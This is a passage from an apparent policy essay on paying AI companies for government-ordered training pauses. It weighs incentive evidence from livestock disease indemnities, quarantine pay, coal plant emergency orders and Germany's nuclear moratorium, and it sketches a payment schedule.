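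The lack of insurance weakens the claim that a better private alternative is available. *Uncompensated Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, goes further and argues that the gains from replacing government compensation with private insurance are likely to be "negligible at best". But the lack of insurance doesn't prove that the government should pay. Insurance may be missing because it would cost more than it is worth, or because large companies can absorb the loss themselves.

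A public scheme could also stop a private insurance market from developing. Suppose a fund pays half of any losses a company hasn't insured. A company that buys another dollar of cover pays the full premium and gives up the 50 cents the fund would have paid it for free. Kaplow shows that this kind of relief leads people to buy too little insurance.

Kaplow does give one argument for payment. Legislatures that don't want to compensate businesses often exempt existing ones from a new rule, which is called grandfathering. If a product is dangerous, he thinks payment is better than grandfathering because production at least stops. An emergency pause that exempted training runs already under way would be close to useless.

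### Bird flu: payment first, conditions later

The US Department of Agriculture has been learning about these incentives by paying poultry farmers market value for flocks it destroys to contain bird flu. *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024), a rule from the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), describes the history of the payments.

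During the outbreak of 2014 and 2015, APHIS spent about $200 million on indemnities, at first paying owners in full whether or not they had a plan for keeping the virus out. It later found that poor precautions had let the virus into some commercial farms. From 2016, larger farms had to state that they had a written plan and were following it. From 2018, state officials had to audit the plan at least every two years, but they audited only paperwork, so a farm could pass without anyone looking at its barns.

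The next outbreak began in 2022 and was much more expensive. By November 2024, APHIS had paid $1.25 billion in indemnities and other compensation. Sixty-seven commercial farms had been infected at least twice, and 19 of them three or more times. Farms with repeated infections received about $227 million in indemnities, roughly 18 percent of the total.

APHIS tightened the conditions for payment on December 31, 2024, to reduce moral hazard. To be paid for new birds in a later infection, a previously infected farm now has to pass an inspection, normally in person, before it brings them in. It then has to pass a video inspection every six months until its state is free of the virus. A farm in the buffer zone around an outbreak also has to pass an inspection before it moves birds in. The rule took effect immediately, and APHIS later reopened it for public comment.

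The repeat infections don't prove that payment made farmers careless. The virus spread mainly through wild birds in this outbreak, and APHIS accepts that a farm can be reinfected despite perfect precautions. There was also no comparison group of similar farms that expected no payment. APHIS found that previously infected farms that volunteered for an inspection had no new infection in the following 180 days, though farmers who volunteer are probably more careful than the rest.

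The experience does show how a payment scheme can go wrong. APHIS knew in 2015 that some farms had poor precautions, but it took nine years and a second, larger outbreak for the agency to make barn inspections a condition of payment.

### Scrapie: higher payments, more reported cases

A study of sheep farmers provides better evidence on reporting. Scrapie is a fatal brain disease of sheep that can take years to show symptoms. From 1952 to 1992, the US government tried to eradicate the disease by paying farmers for infected animals. A farmer who suspected a sheep was sick could report it and collect the payment, keep it for breeding, or quietly send it to slaughter.

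Kuchler and Hamm (2000), in *Animal disease incidence and indemnity eradication programs*, compared the number of confirmed cases each year with the ratio of the maximum payment to the market price of a slaughter lamb. The payment for registered sheep began at $75, rose to $90 in 1976, and from 1979 was two thirds of the appraised value, up to $300. In some years the government destroyed the whole flock when it found a case, which gave farmers a reason not to report cases.

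In years when farmers did not risk losing their flock by reporting a case, a 1 percent rise in the relative payment went with 1.75 percent more confirmed cases in the short run and 3.39 percent more over about two years. At those rates, a 10 percent rise would bring in about 18 percent more cases at first and 38 percent more eventually. When farmers did face that risk, the short-run response was slightly weaker, at 1.55 percent.

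More scrapie cases could mean that farmers were searching harder or letting more sheep get sick. Kuchler and Hamm's model allows for both. A higher payment raises the share of susceptible animals that farmers find, but it also gives farmers who know how to breed such animals a reason to breed more, so the total number of susceptible animals can rise or fall. Kuchler and Hamm thought searching was the more likely explanation, because scientists didn't know how scrapie spread, and farmers were unlikely to have worked it out and kept it secret.

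Events in 1993 support them. The government made a last offer to buy infected sheep that year, and confirmed cases rose to more than double the number in the year before or the years after. The disease develops so slowly that it is unlikely to have doubled and then halved in two years, so farmers had probably been holding back cases and reported them when they learned that the payments were about to stop.

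Unlike the sheep farmers, AI companies know a good deal about how to make a training run riskier, for example by giving a model more access to the internet or cutting back on testing. If reports of danger doubled after Congress promised to pay for pauses, officials would struggle to tell whether companies were reporting more honestly or taking more risks.

### Quarantine pay in Israel

Two surveys early in the COVID-19 pandemic tested whether payment affects people's willingness to obey an emergency order. In *Income assurances are a crucial factor in determining public compliance with self-isolation*, Bodas and Peleg (2020) asked Israeli adults whether they would stay home for two weeks if a medical official told them to, first assuming that the state would replace lost wages and then assuming that it would not. Bodas, Wine and Peleg (2023) reported later rounds of the same questions in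 *Public conformism with health regulation is crumbling as COVID-19 becomes a chronic threat*.

| Survey | People asked | Would comply with pay | Would comply without pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 563 | 94% | Under 57% |
| March 2020 | 511 | 96% | 71% |
| January 2022 | 503 | 81% | 38% |

Payment made a large difference in every round. The difference was smallest in March 2020, when people were most worried and trusted the health ministry most. By January 2022, the share who trusted the ministry's instructions had fallen from about 75 percent to 25 percent. Fewer people then said they would comply even with pay, though only 6 percent refused outright. Across all rounds, trust was a major predictor of who would comply without pay. Officials who ordered a training pause without explaining the danger might have trouble making up for that with money.

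The surveys probably overstate the effect of payment. They recorded what people said they would do, and each person heard the two questions in a row, which draws attention to the money. In the two 2020 surveys, most of those who stopped saying yes without pay were unsure, and in March only about 7 percent refused outright. Some of the unsure would presumably have stayed home if ordered to. By January 2022, though, 29 percent refused outright without pay.

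### How much AI companies resemble farmers

No known study has tested how AI companies respond to a promise of payment, so all of this evidence has to be extrapolated from farms and households to a few very large companies.

The biggest difference is that rent for idle chips doesn't give an AI company its lead back. A farmer who receives the market value of a sick sheep can buy a healthy one, and a worker who receives lost wages is about as well off as before. The farm and quarantine results therefore probably overstate how much rent alone would increase cooperation. A payment large enough to make up for the lost lead would be closer to what the farmer and worker receive, but it would bring back the problem of reckless runs, and nobody knows how to calculate it.

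Officials can also watch a few AI companies much more easily than thousands of farms or millions of homes. One hundred thousand chips draw about 140 megawatts, and a company that kept them all running during a complete shutdown would have trouble hiding it. An order that banned only training would be harder to check, since the chips could be serving customers. Even so, inspectors with legal powers could probably enforce the order without paying anyone. But they couldn't easily see an alarming test result on a company's own servers, so a company that finds one is in much the same position as the sheep farmer.

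The effect of promised payment also depends on a company's size. A start-up that could go bankrupt during a two-month pause is like a farmer with one flock, and it might well report a problem only if it expected prompt payment of its rent and salaries. The largest companies can survive the loss, and they have the staff to claim as much as any compensation formula allows. The same scheme could therefore encourage small companies to report problems honestly while mostly paying large ones for skilled accounting.

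Pausing a large company's rivals at the same time might do more to win its cooperation than paying it rent, because the company would keep most of its lead. But this would also stop companies whose training runs had given no cause for alarm, and they might have the stronger claim to compensation.

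## How a duty to pay changes what governments do

The officials who issue pause orders respond to incentives too. Supporters of compensation argue that officials ignore costs that fall on other people, a problem called fiscal illusion. A duty to pay, they argue, would make officials notice those costs and issue fewer unjustified orders.

The argument that a government will order fewer pauses if it has to pay for them is weaker at each step than it looks. It comes from the economics of pollution, where a factory that has to pay for the damage its smoke does will usually emit less smoke, and a government agency isn't much like a factory.

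### Whether officials ignore costs they don't pay

Levinson (2000) argued in *Making Government Pay* that governments don't respond to costs the way private companies do. A company's managers want profit, so having to pay changes what they do. An official earns the same salary whether or not the agency has money left at the end of the year. Officials want to win elections, get promoted and stay out of scandals, so they mind spending money only if it hurts them politically.

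A loss that nobody compensates can also hurt officials politically, because those who bear it vote, donate, hire lobbyists and talk to reporters. If a pause order cost a large AI company $1 billion, the company would complain to the White House almost immediately. An official might well feel more political pressure from that loss than from the same sum spread over all taxpayers.

Even voters who pay for compensation themselves may approve a bad project. Suppose a town of 100 people votes on a project that would give 60 of them $3 each and cost the other 40 $5 each. The 60 vote for it, although it does $200 of harm for $180 of benefit. If the town must compensate the losers, it needs a tax of $2 a head. Because the losers pay this tax too, and so fund part of their own compensation, the 60 still come out $1 ahead each and vote for the project again.

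Farber (1992), in *Public Choice and Just Compensation*, reached a similar conclusion from public choice theory, which assumes that people pursue their own interests in politics much as they do in markets. A few owners with a lot to lose organize more easily than millions of taxpayers who each lose a few cents. Legislators will therefore often compensate organized owners even when the constitution doesn't require it. Requiring payment shifts the cost of a project from people who would fight it to people who hardly notice it, which could lead to more projects. Farber thought equal treatment was a better reason for the duty, since requiring payment gives unorganized owners the compensation that organized ones would get anyway.

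Farber's account fits the airlines well, since Congress gave them $5 billion within two weeks of September 11, but it doesn't fit the gold mine owners, whom Congress never paid. So officials can ignore a large private loss, at least during a world war. They would find it easier to ignore a start-up with one training run than a company the President's advisers talk to every week.

### Whether payment makes them notice

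When a takings claim succeeds, the Judgment Fund normally pays instead of the agency, probably years after the official who signed the order has left. A month's rent on 100,000 idle chips, estimated earlier at $197 million, equals about 15 minutes of federal spending, so the liability seems unlikely to worry a cabinet secretary.

Some scholars reply that paying judgments does hurt politicians, because it leaves them less money to spend on what their supporters want. This argument is fairly persuasive for a small city but much less so for a national government that borrows what it needs.

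Congress could make the agency pay instead, but that might not work either. In a 2016 study of 100 US law enforcement agencies, the law professor Joanna Schwartz found that about half contributed to the cost of lawsuits against them. Some big departments paid millions of dollars a year from their own budgets but felt little financial pressure, because the city had given them money for lawsuits or covered the overruns. An AI agency that asked Congress for a "pause reserve" every year could be similarly insulated from the cost of its pauses.

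### Whether they then issue fewer bad orders

An official who feels the cost of compensation will issue fewer pause orders, but not necessarily fewer bad ones, because the rent on idle chips is the same whether or not the pause prevents a disaster. A factory owner who pays for pollution also earns revenue from what the factory makes, but an agency earns nothing by stopping a dangerous training run. Charging the agency for the cost of its orders could therefore make it too reluctant to issue them.

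Requiring the government to pay can still help to separate good orders from bad ones. Stephenson (2008), in *The Price of Public Action*, argues that courts should often protect constitutional rights by making questionable policies more burdensome to adopt. This is useful when the government knows more than the judges do, because officials will accept the extra burden only if they think the policy is important. A judge can't easily tell whether a half-trained model is dangerous. An agency's willingness to give up $197 million from its own budget would be some evidence that it believed the model was dangerous, but its willingness to pay from the Judgment Fund would not.

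Congress could also burden the agency without making it pay. It could require the head of the agency to sign detailed findings every two weeks, which would take time that senior officials would rather spend elsewhere.

### Ackerman's payments to detainees

In 2004, the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed that the government compensate every innocent person it detains in an emergency. Under his plan, officials could hold suspects for a limited time after a major terrorist attack on less evidence than the law normally requires, so they would inevitably detain many people who had done nothing. The compensation would come out of the budget of the agency running the emergency response.

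Ackerman gave two reasons for paying people detained by mistake. The first was justice, since legislatures tend to forget them. Congress waited until 1988 to award $20,000 each to Japanese Americans whom the government had interned during World War II, and only those still alive (or, in some cases, a surviving spouse or parent) could receive it. The second was efficiency. An agency that pays for every day of detention has a reason to find out quickly whom it has locked up by mistake, instead of using all its staff to arrest more people.

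Ackerman expected the objection that Congress would refund the agency, and answered that an agency would be taking a risk if it counted on a full refund. That seems right, but it only supports expecting a modest effect from the duty to pay. Ackerman also proposed that the emergency powers lapse unless the legislature renewed them at short intervals, with a larger majority each time.

A critic in The New York Review of Books thought the whole plan would make overreach worse, because officials could round up thousands of suspects without having to convince a court that they had any factual basis for doing so.

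Payment for detainees is easier to defend on these grounds than payment for AI companies. The people detained in a dragnet are often poor, unpopular or foreign, so officials face little political pressure over their losses unless those losses appear in a budget. A large AI company can put pressure on officials without being compensated. The argument about time still applies to AI companies, because a pause that began for a good reason may last months longer than it should, and having to pay for each day encourages officials to keep checking whether they still need the order.

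### A simple model of the official's decision

Payment can affect both what an order costs an official and how hard other people fight it. In a simple model, the official issues the order if

public benefit + personal gain > felt cost + expected resistance

Public benefit is what the official thinks the pause is worth to the public. Personal gain could be votes, publicity or revenge. Felt cost is the part of the order's cost that the official cares about. Resistance includes lawsuits, lobbying and bad press.

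Suppose, for illustration, that a pause costs the company 100. The official feels a tenth of any loss the company bears, a twentieth of anything the general Treasury pays, and all of anything the agency pays from its own budget. Expected resistance equals 40 percent of the company's uncompensated loss. Nobody has measured any of these numbers.

| Who pays the company | Felt cost | Expected resistance | Benefit plus gain must exceed |
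|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Treasury pays rent of 20 | 9 | 32 | 41 |
| Treasury pays the full 100 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Agency pays rent of 20 | 28 | 32 | 60 |
| Agency pays the full 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The pause is worth ordering only if its public benefit is above 100. Without payment, the official issues some orders that aren't worth it. Full payment from the Treasury makes this far worse, because the company stops fighting the orders and the official bears almost none of the expense. Payment from the agency's own budget restrains the official. Paying only rent changes little in either direction, because rent covers so little of the company's loss.

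Compensation reduces the overuse of pauses only if the expense deters governments more than the payment weakens companies' opposition. Supporters of compensation usually discuss the first effect and overlook the second.

The model also gives an awkward result if officials undervalue the benefit of a pause, which they might do because agencies get little credit for preventing disasters. If an official counts only half of the public benefit and has nothing to gain personally, then without payment the official orders a pause only when the true benefit exceeds 100. That is the right threshold, because the two errors cancel out. If the agency has to pay in full, the threshold rises to 200, and the official lets many dangerous training runs continue.

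### Needed orders that nobody issues

The Supreme Court worried in *Tahoe-Sierra* that officials who had to pay for a moratorium would rush their planning. An agency paying $6.6 million a day for 100,000 idle chips might lift a pause before engineers had found the fault, or might never order a pause at all. For fiscal 2024, Congress let the Commerce Department spend up to $10 million, enough to pay for about 36 hours of such a pause, on its AI Safety Institute, which was set up to test advanced models.

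Investment treaties offer some evidence of how a duty to pay affects governments. Many of these treaties let a foreign company claim damages from a government before an arbitration tribunal. Critics say governments delay or drop useful rules because they fear these claims, an effect called regulatory chill.

The best-known example began in 2011, when Philip Morris brought a treaty claim against Australia over a law requiring plain cigarette packs. New Zealand announced in February 2013 that it would adopt the same rule, but would first wait to see how Australia's legal cases turned out. The tribunal dismissed Philip Morris's claim in December 2015, and New Zealand passed its law in 2016. Australia was also defending the law at the World Trade Organization, so the treaty claim may not have been the main reason for the wait.

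Canada went further and dropped a rule altogether. In 1997 it banned trade in a gasoline additive called MMT, and the American manufacturer, Ethyl, claimed $251 million under the North American Free Trade Agreement. Canada lifted the ban in 1998 and paid Ethyl about $13 million. But Canada had just lost a dispute with some of its own provinces over the ban, so it might have had to lift it anyway.

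Broader studies have reached different conclusions. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott interviewed officials in Ontario for a 2016 article and found that ministries had changed how they vetted new proposals to account for trade and investment claims. For her 2014 doctoral thesis, Christine Côté looked for a chilling effect on health, safety and environmental rules in several countries and found no clear sign of one. Rules that nobody proposed are very hard to count, so her null result is weak evidence that no chilling occurred.

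It seems plausible that a duty to pay would chill governments by making them delay, and delay is the worst form of chill for an emergency power. New Zealand could wait three years for a ruling about cigarette packs, but an agency can't wait even three days if it thinks someone is stealing a model's weights. But a fixed daily rent would at least be predictable, whereas officials facing a treaty claim don't know whether they will owe nothing or hundreds of millions.

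### Companies that stop objecting

The company usually knows more about its model than anyone in government does, so if a pause is pointless, the company will probably be the first to realize it and to challenge the pause in court. Full payment would remove much of its reason to do so. Customers and rival researchers might still object, but they have less evidence and may have no right to sue.

The danger comes from a generous indemnity, especially in an industry-wide pause where no company is losing ground to a domestic rival. Just compensation alone wouldn't have this effect, because a company that gets back a seventh of its loss still has reason to fight over the other six sevenths.

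### Payments as favors

An official who controls payments can also use them to reward friends, for example by pausing a friendly company's failing training run and paying the company generously for the pause.

A strict duty to pay market value discourages this kind of corruption. *The Hidden Function of Takings Compensation*, an essay in the Virginia Law Review, argues that this is the real purpose of compensation. If politicians could take property without paying, they could give it to supporters or charge owners for leaving their property alone. Having to pay for what they take makes both less profitable.

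On this view, the amount of compensation matters as much as the duty to pay it. Officials could threaten a company with a ruinous order if the amount were too low, or use the payment as a subsidy if it were too high. An amount set by a court or a fixed formula would be harder for officials to manipulate than one set under the airline act, which required proof "to the satisfaction of the President".

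Settlements are a weak point because the executive branch can pay them from the Judgment Fund without a vote in Congress. In 2016 the Obama administration used the Fund to pay Iran $1.3 billion in interest on a decades-old dispute over an arms purchase. Thirteen of the payments were for $99,999,999.99 each, because officials have to split claims of $100 million or more. The administration had legal authority to make the settlement, and it may have been a good one. But a President who wanted to favor an AI company could settle its claim generously in the same way.

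### An official who wants to cripple a rival

Payment would hardly deter an official whose aim is to hurt a particular company. A President might want to punish a company whose executives have criticized the administration, or to help a competitor run by a friend. In the model, such a pause has no public benefit, so the decision depends only on the President's personal gain. With a gain of 55, the President orders the pause when nobody pays but not when the agency pays rent. With a gain of 500, the President orders it in every row of the table.

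Rent also covers only a fraction of the harm from a pause, so the government pays for much less damage than the official causes, and the money isn't the official's own. Payment would probably come due under the next President.

A quick injunction is a much better defense than compensation, because a judge who lifts the order in the first week denies the official what they wanted from it. A company that would receive only rent for the pause would still have strong reason to seek an injunction.

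### Coal plants and section 202(c)

Recent US emergency orders to power plants come close to testing what officials do when other people pay. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order plants to run in an emergency, and since May 2025 the department has used it to keep old plants available when their owners had planned to close them. An order lasts up to 90 days, the department can renew it, and electricity customers bear most of the cost. These orders make a company operate, whereas a pause order would make it stop, so the comparison applies only to officials' incentives.

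The first order went to the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, days before it was due to retire. According to Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*, the department issued its seventh order for the plant on November 13, 2026, and the owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open. That is over half a million dollars a day. By September, Kelly, Jagetia and Hauser (2026), who work for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), had counted seven plants under such orders in *The health harms of keeping fossil fuel plants from retiring*. EDF is fighting the orders in court.

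Other cost figures also come mostly from opponents. The Sierra Club estimated the cost for all the plants at about $550 million a year (Howland (2026), *DOE emergency orders are incurring additional costs. What are the benefits?*). EDF estimated that a plant in Florida cost customers $25.6 million (Green (2026), *Trump Orders to Keep Florida Coal Plant Running Cost Ratepayers Millions*).

| Plant | Orders so far | Reported cost | Whose figure |
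|---|---|---|---|
| J.H. Campbell, Michigan | Seven, the latest to February 12, 2027 | Over $300 million | The owner |
| Craig Unit 1, Colorado | At least four since December 30, 2025 | No total reported | |
| Stanton, Florida | Several in a row | $25.6 million | EDF |
| All plants, June 2026 | | About $550 million a year | Sierra Club |

The benefits are disputed. Howland's *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?* (2026) notes that some of the units ran when the grid was under strain and may have helped, but that two of the six plants that received orders in 2025 generated no electricity in the first quarter of 2026. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Coal-Fired Generation Operational in the Midwest* (2026) maintains that the Midwest order reduces energy costs.

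On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that the first Campbell order had exceeded the department's power. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the section covers a risk of substantial harm from an electricity shortage that requires the department in particular to act immediately. Earlier administrations had used the section for short crises such as storms and wartime blackouts. Two months after the ruling, the department renewed the Campbell order anyway. A group of states led by West Virginia has asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling restricts the department "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*).

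Officials who pay nothing for their orders to keep coal plants open have renewed them repeatedly, much as the theory of fiscal illusion predicts. But they might have willingly paid for the orders, since keeping coal plants open is one of the administration's declared aims, and in September 2025 the Department of Energy announced $625 million in funding for the coal industry.

Consumers Energy, the investor-owned company that runs Campbell, had spent years arranging to close the plant and hadn't asked for the order. But it joined the lawsuit on the government's side to protect its right to recover the costs from customers.

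Two of Craig's owners, Tri-State and Platte River, instead asked the Department of Energy to withdraw the order, calling it an unconstitutional taking of their property. Both are nonprofits that belong to the customers and communities they serve, as Canary Media points out, so passing on the cost means charging their own members. They argued that it was unclear how they could recover the money, and that anything they did recover would come from other private parties, not from the government that took the property. The department considered their arguments and reached the same result. The two owners objected again in the summer, after another renewal (Tri-State and Platte River's *Request for Rehearing of Order No. 202-26-31*).

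The company that expected someone else to pay defended the order, while those that expected to pay themselves fought it. The example covers only a handful of companies, and a big utility has other reasons to stay on good terms with the federal government. But it is the clearest real example of payment lowering resistance, and it involves an emergency power.

States and environmental groups brought the case against the Campbell order. If the Treasury had covered the full cost, Michigan residents' bills wouldn't have gone up, and the state would have had one less reason to sue. It would still have cared about the pollution and its own authority over power plants. Nobody living near a data center would have comparable reasons to challenge a pause in training, so an overlong pause with full compensation might have no opponent.

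### Germany's nuclear moratorium

Germany's shutdown of nuclear reactors in 2011 was much more like a stop order. An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan on March 11. Within four days, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium that would keep the seven oldest German reactors, and an eighth that was already offline, shut while experts reviewed their safety. The federal government asked the states to issue the orders under a section of the Atomic Energy Act that allows a temporary shutdown when a plant is dangerous. The companies still owned their reactors, and nobody promised them compensation.

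The personal gain in this case was votes, since two states were holding elections on March 27. According to leaked minutes of a meeting with industry leaders, the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, said the moratorium was due to the elections. Brüderle denied it, and the industry association called the minutes a mistake. But public alarm about nuclear power was real, and a government might honestly have wanted time to think.

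RWE, which owned two reactors at Biblis in the state of Hesse, sued on April 1. In February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled the orders unlawful. The state hadn't given RWE a hearing first, and it hadn't shown that the reactors met the statute's conditions for a shutdown. The Federal Administrative Court refused to allow an appeal. The earthquake in Japan hadn't made the Biblis reactors more dangerous, though it may have given officials a reason to review their safety.

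RWE then claimed about €235 million in damages for the three months, E.ON about €380 million and EnBW about €261 million. Courts in Bonn and Hannover dismissed EnBW's and E.ON's claims in 2016 because those companies had obeyed the orders without challenging them. Under German law, companies can't collect damages from the state for a loss they could have prevented by going to court. No court is known to have awarded RWE any money for the moratorium either.

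These claims are separate from the €2.4 billion that the German government agreed to pay four energy companies in 2021, which some people mistake for compensation for the moratorium. That settlement compensated the companies for a law passed in the summer of 2011, which closed the eight reactors permanently and set closing dates for the rest. The Federal Constitutional Court had held that the companies were owed some compensation because they had lost electricity that earlier law entitled them to produce, and because some had invested money after the government extended the reactors' lives in 2010.

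Possible damages of nearly €900 million didn't stop anyone from issuing the orders. One reason may be that nobody knew which government would have to pay. Hesse later said the federal government was responsible because it had asked for the shutdown, and the federal environment ministry said Hesse was responsible because it had mishandled the hearing. Damages are a weak restraint on a government when they are uncertain and another government might have to pay them.

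The German rule on damages has the advantage that a company must object before it can collect money, so the prospect of payment gives it no reason to stay silent. Copying the whole rule would be dangerous for AI, because in Germany a lawsuit generally suspends the order unless officials have demanded immediate enforcement, and the Hannover court thought E.ON could have kept its reactors running by suing. An American version could require the company to stop training at once and file its objection during the pause.

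## Rules that pay for some pauses and not others

Companies can become careless if the government pays for every pause, and officials can ignore what their orders cost if it pays for none. The economists Miceli and Segerson proposed, in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1994, two rules meant to avoid both problems. Under the first, the government pays only if the regulator acted inefficiently, by ordering a restriction that cost more than it was worth. Under the second, it pays only if the owner's original investment was efficient. Miceli and Segerson were writing about land, but the algebra also applies to training runs.

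### How each extreme goes wrong

Suppose a company spends x million dollars on a training run, and the finished model is worth V(x) = 20√x million dollars. There is a 20 percent chance that a danger appears during training that would do $500 million of harm. A pause prevents the harm but makes the run worthless. (A real pause would usually only delay it.)

The company finishes the model 80 percent of the time, so the efficient amount to spend, x*, maximizes 0.8V(x) − x. That amount is $64 million, which produces a model worth $160 million. A company that expects full compensation collects V(x) whether or not officials pause the run, so it maximizes V(x) − x and spends $100 million. The extra $36 million adds $40 million to the model's value, but the company finishes the model only 80 percent of the time, so the average gain is $32 million.

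Without compensation, the company spends the right amount, but an official who considers only the agency's own budget can destroy a $160 million training run to prevent $5 million of harm.

A fixed payment of $160 million for any pause would correct both errors. The company couldn't raise the payment by spending more, and an official who had to pay it would order a pause only to prevent at least that much harm. But taxpayers would pay $160 million for every justified pause.

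Miceli and Segerson also describe the economist Benjamin Hermalin's "buy-back" rule, which lets an owner escape a restriction by paying the government what the restriction is worth to the public. An AI company could then keep training if it paid for the expected harm. No company could pay for a catastrophe, so the rule would be useless in the most serious emergencies.

### The two threshold rules

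Let B be the harm that a pause prevents and C the compensation. The rule that looks at the regulator's conduct (the regulator rule) is:

C = V(x) if B < V(x*)

C = 0 if B ≥ V(x*)

If there is no danger, an official who pauses the run must pay compensation and gets nothing in return, so the official lets the run continue. If there is a $500 million danger, the official orders the pause and pays nothing. The company can foresee that it will lose the run without compensation whenever the danger is real, so it spends $64 million.

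The rule that looks at the company's conduct (the owner rule) is:

C = V(x) if x ≤ x*

C = 0 if x > x*

A company that spends $64 million gets $160 million either from the finished model or from the government, for a profit of $96 million. If it spends any more, it loses its right to compensation and its expected profit falls below $64 million, so it stops at $64 million. The government then owes $160 million for any pause, so the official orders one only if it prevents at least that much harm.

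Both rules lead to the same spending and the same pauses. Miceli and Segerson (2007) call the difference "purely distributional" in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation*. In this example, the owner rule transfers an average of $32 million from taxpayers to the company.

Raising taxes to fund compensation also has economic costs, which favors the regulator rule because nobody is paid under it if everyone behaves as predicted. But Kim and Lee (2017), in *Efficiency-Dominating Economic Theory of Regulatory Takings*, point out that leaving owners unpaid creates the demoralization costs Michelman described, which the model leaves out.

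### What a court would have to know

To apply the regulator rule, a court has to estimate the harm the pause prevented and what the run would have been worth if the company had spent the right amount. Under the owner rule, the court can ignore the harm in the case before it, but it still has to work out the right amount to spend, which depends on how likely a pause was when the company started.

Nobody can observe a disaster that didn't happen. Kim and Lee doubt that courts can make such calculations, and they warn that a government can exaggerate the probability of danger. Suppose officials persuade the court that the probability was 50 percent instead of 20. Efficient spending falls to $25 million, and the model's value at that level falls to $100 million. Under the owner rule, a company that sensibly spent $64 million now appears to have spent too much and gets nothing. Under the regulator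 rule, officials can order a pause that prevents only $120 million of harm without paying for it.

Small errors in estimating the harm also matter. A court that puts the harm at $159 million awards the company $160 million, but a court that puts it at $161 million awards nothing.

Kim and Lee also object that the model assumes the size of the harm is unrelated to the size of the investment. This is a serious problem for AI, because a larger run may well produce a more dangerous model. Spending is also a poor measure of a company's care, since $10 million spent on more chips may not make a run safer, as the same amount spent on security would. A better test for a statute would be whether the company followed specific safety rules. The economist Robert Innes proposed a similar rule for land, under which owners receive compensation only if they took efficient steps to protect the land's public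 value, such as wildlife habitat.

### A payment schedule for pause orders

Congress could borrow from both rules without requiring courts to calculate x*. The schedule below is an illustration, and its numbers are guesses. "Rent" means the market rent of the chips assigned to the paused run. The pause order lapses unless an independent panel confirms it by the tenth day.

| Situation | Company receives per day | Treasury pays | Agency pays |
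|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Days 11–30 | Rent | Rent | Nothing |
| Days 31–60 | 1.5 × rent | Rent | 0.5 × rent |
| Day 61 onward | 2 × rent | Rent | Rent |
| Any day on which the order was unjustified | 3 × rent | Rent | 2 × rent |
| Officials singled out one company | Half as much again | No change | The extra |
| The company hid the danger or broke a safety rule that contributed to it | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

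The ten unpaid days are meant to keep agency officials from hesitating over money on the first night. Their main weakness is that officials could avoid paying by issuing one ten-day order after another. Under English planning law, councils can use a temporary stop notice to halt building work for up to 56 days (28 before April 2024), but they can't issue a second one against the same activity unless they have first taken some other enforcement action. A pause statute could instead count all pause days in any 12-month period toward the ten unpaid days.

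Paying rent on the chips from the eleventh day of a pause covers a loss the company can prove, and the amount is small enough that the company still has reason to be careful. Because an order that bans only training barely lowers a chip's market rent, the statute would have to set compensation at the full rent minus what the company earned, or reasonably could have earned, by using the chips for something else.

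The rate rises with each renewal to make officials reconsider whether they still need the order. But some faults take six months to find, and the danger is no smaller in the fifth month than in the first. High rates could also encourage officials who favor the companies to order more pauses. Pecorino (2009), in *Optimal Compensation for Regulatory Takings*, showed in a model that a government biased toward the companies it regulates may regulate them more if it has to compensate them, because the payments benefit those companies.

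Like the biosecurity conditions on bird flu payments, the conditions on safety and reporting give a company a reason to act responsibly before the emergency. Their weakness is that an investigator can find a broken rule at almost any large company. Planning law in England and Wales shows how far such conditions can go. Sensibly, a council doesn't have to compensate an owner for losses the owner could have avoided by providing the information the council required. The council also owes nothing for stopping an activity that breached planning rules. In *Huddlestone v Bassetlaw* (2019), covered by Local Government Lawyer, the owner received no compensation even though the council's underlying enforcement notice had failed.

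The owner rule has a similar gap. A company that spends $65 million instead of $64 million loses all protection, so an official can pause its run for no reason and without compensation. Under the schedule, therefore, breaking a rule cancels payment only if the violation contributed to a real danger.

The extra payment for a company that officials single out reflects Miceli and Segerson's point that a broad restriction offsets part of each owner's loss by restricting the neighbors too, while an owner restricted alone gets no such benefit. "Singled out" has to mean that officials left comparable training runs alone, since an order may cover one company because only one has a problem. An official could avoid the extra charge by also pausing two harmless start-ups, which would make things worse.

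Quick partial payment would keep a small company solvent while it disputed the rest. The government could pay 75 percent of its own estimate each month, the same share Section 706 gives an owner who sues. If the panel later found that the company had hidden the danger, the company would have to repay the money but might already be bankrupt.

### Charging the agency

Welsh councils provide some of the better evidence on what happens when the body that issues an order has to pay for it. A council that serves an ordinary stop notice may owe compensation if the notice fails. Welsh Government's *Research into the Review of the Planning Enforcement System in Wales* (2013) surveyed the country's 25 planning authorities and named compensation as an important reason they served so few stop notices. The 23 that replied reported only five in 30 months, compared with 603 enforcement notices.

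Councils in England could also use temporary stop notices, which carry much less risk of compensation, and they issued 250 to 300 a year. England has more than a dozen times as many planning authorities as Wales, but if each had issued notices at the Welsh rate for ordinary stop notices, the total would have been only about 30 a year. The lower risk of compensation probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because a temporary notice also takes effect at once and the owner can't appeal to a minister against it. Scottish councils told the researchers that both the lack of an appeal and the low threat of compensation made them more willing to use temporary notices.

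Even a small risk of having to pay compensation may deter councils. The law firm Ashfords suggests in *Should councils consider greater use of temporary stop notices* that compensation is probably the main reason councils have been reluctant to issue temporary stop notices.

The Welsh report doesn't show whether the stop notices that councils didn't issue would have been justified. It does mention the opposite danger, that councils might misuse an order that costs them little and that owners can't appeal. For AI, this is a reason to charge the agency for long or unjustified pauses but not for the first month of a justified one. The charge would probably deter a federal agency less than it deters a Welsh council, because Congress can reimburse the agency.

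### Three pauses under the same schedule

Suppose the chips in a training run rent for $1 million a day (about 15,000 H100s at the lower of the two rents used earlier), and the company loses $7 million a day in total from a pause, including delayed sales.

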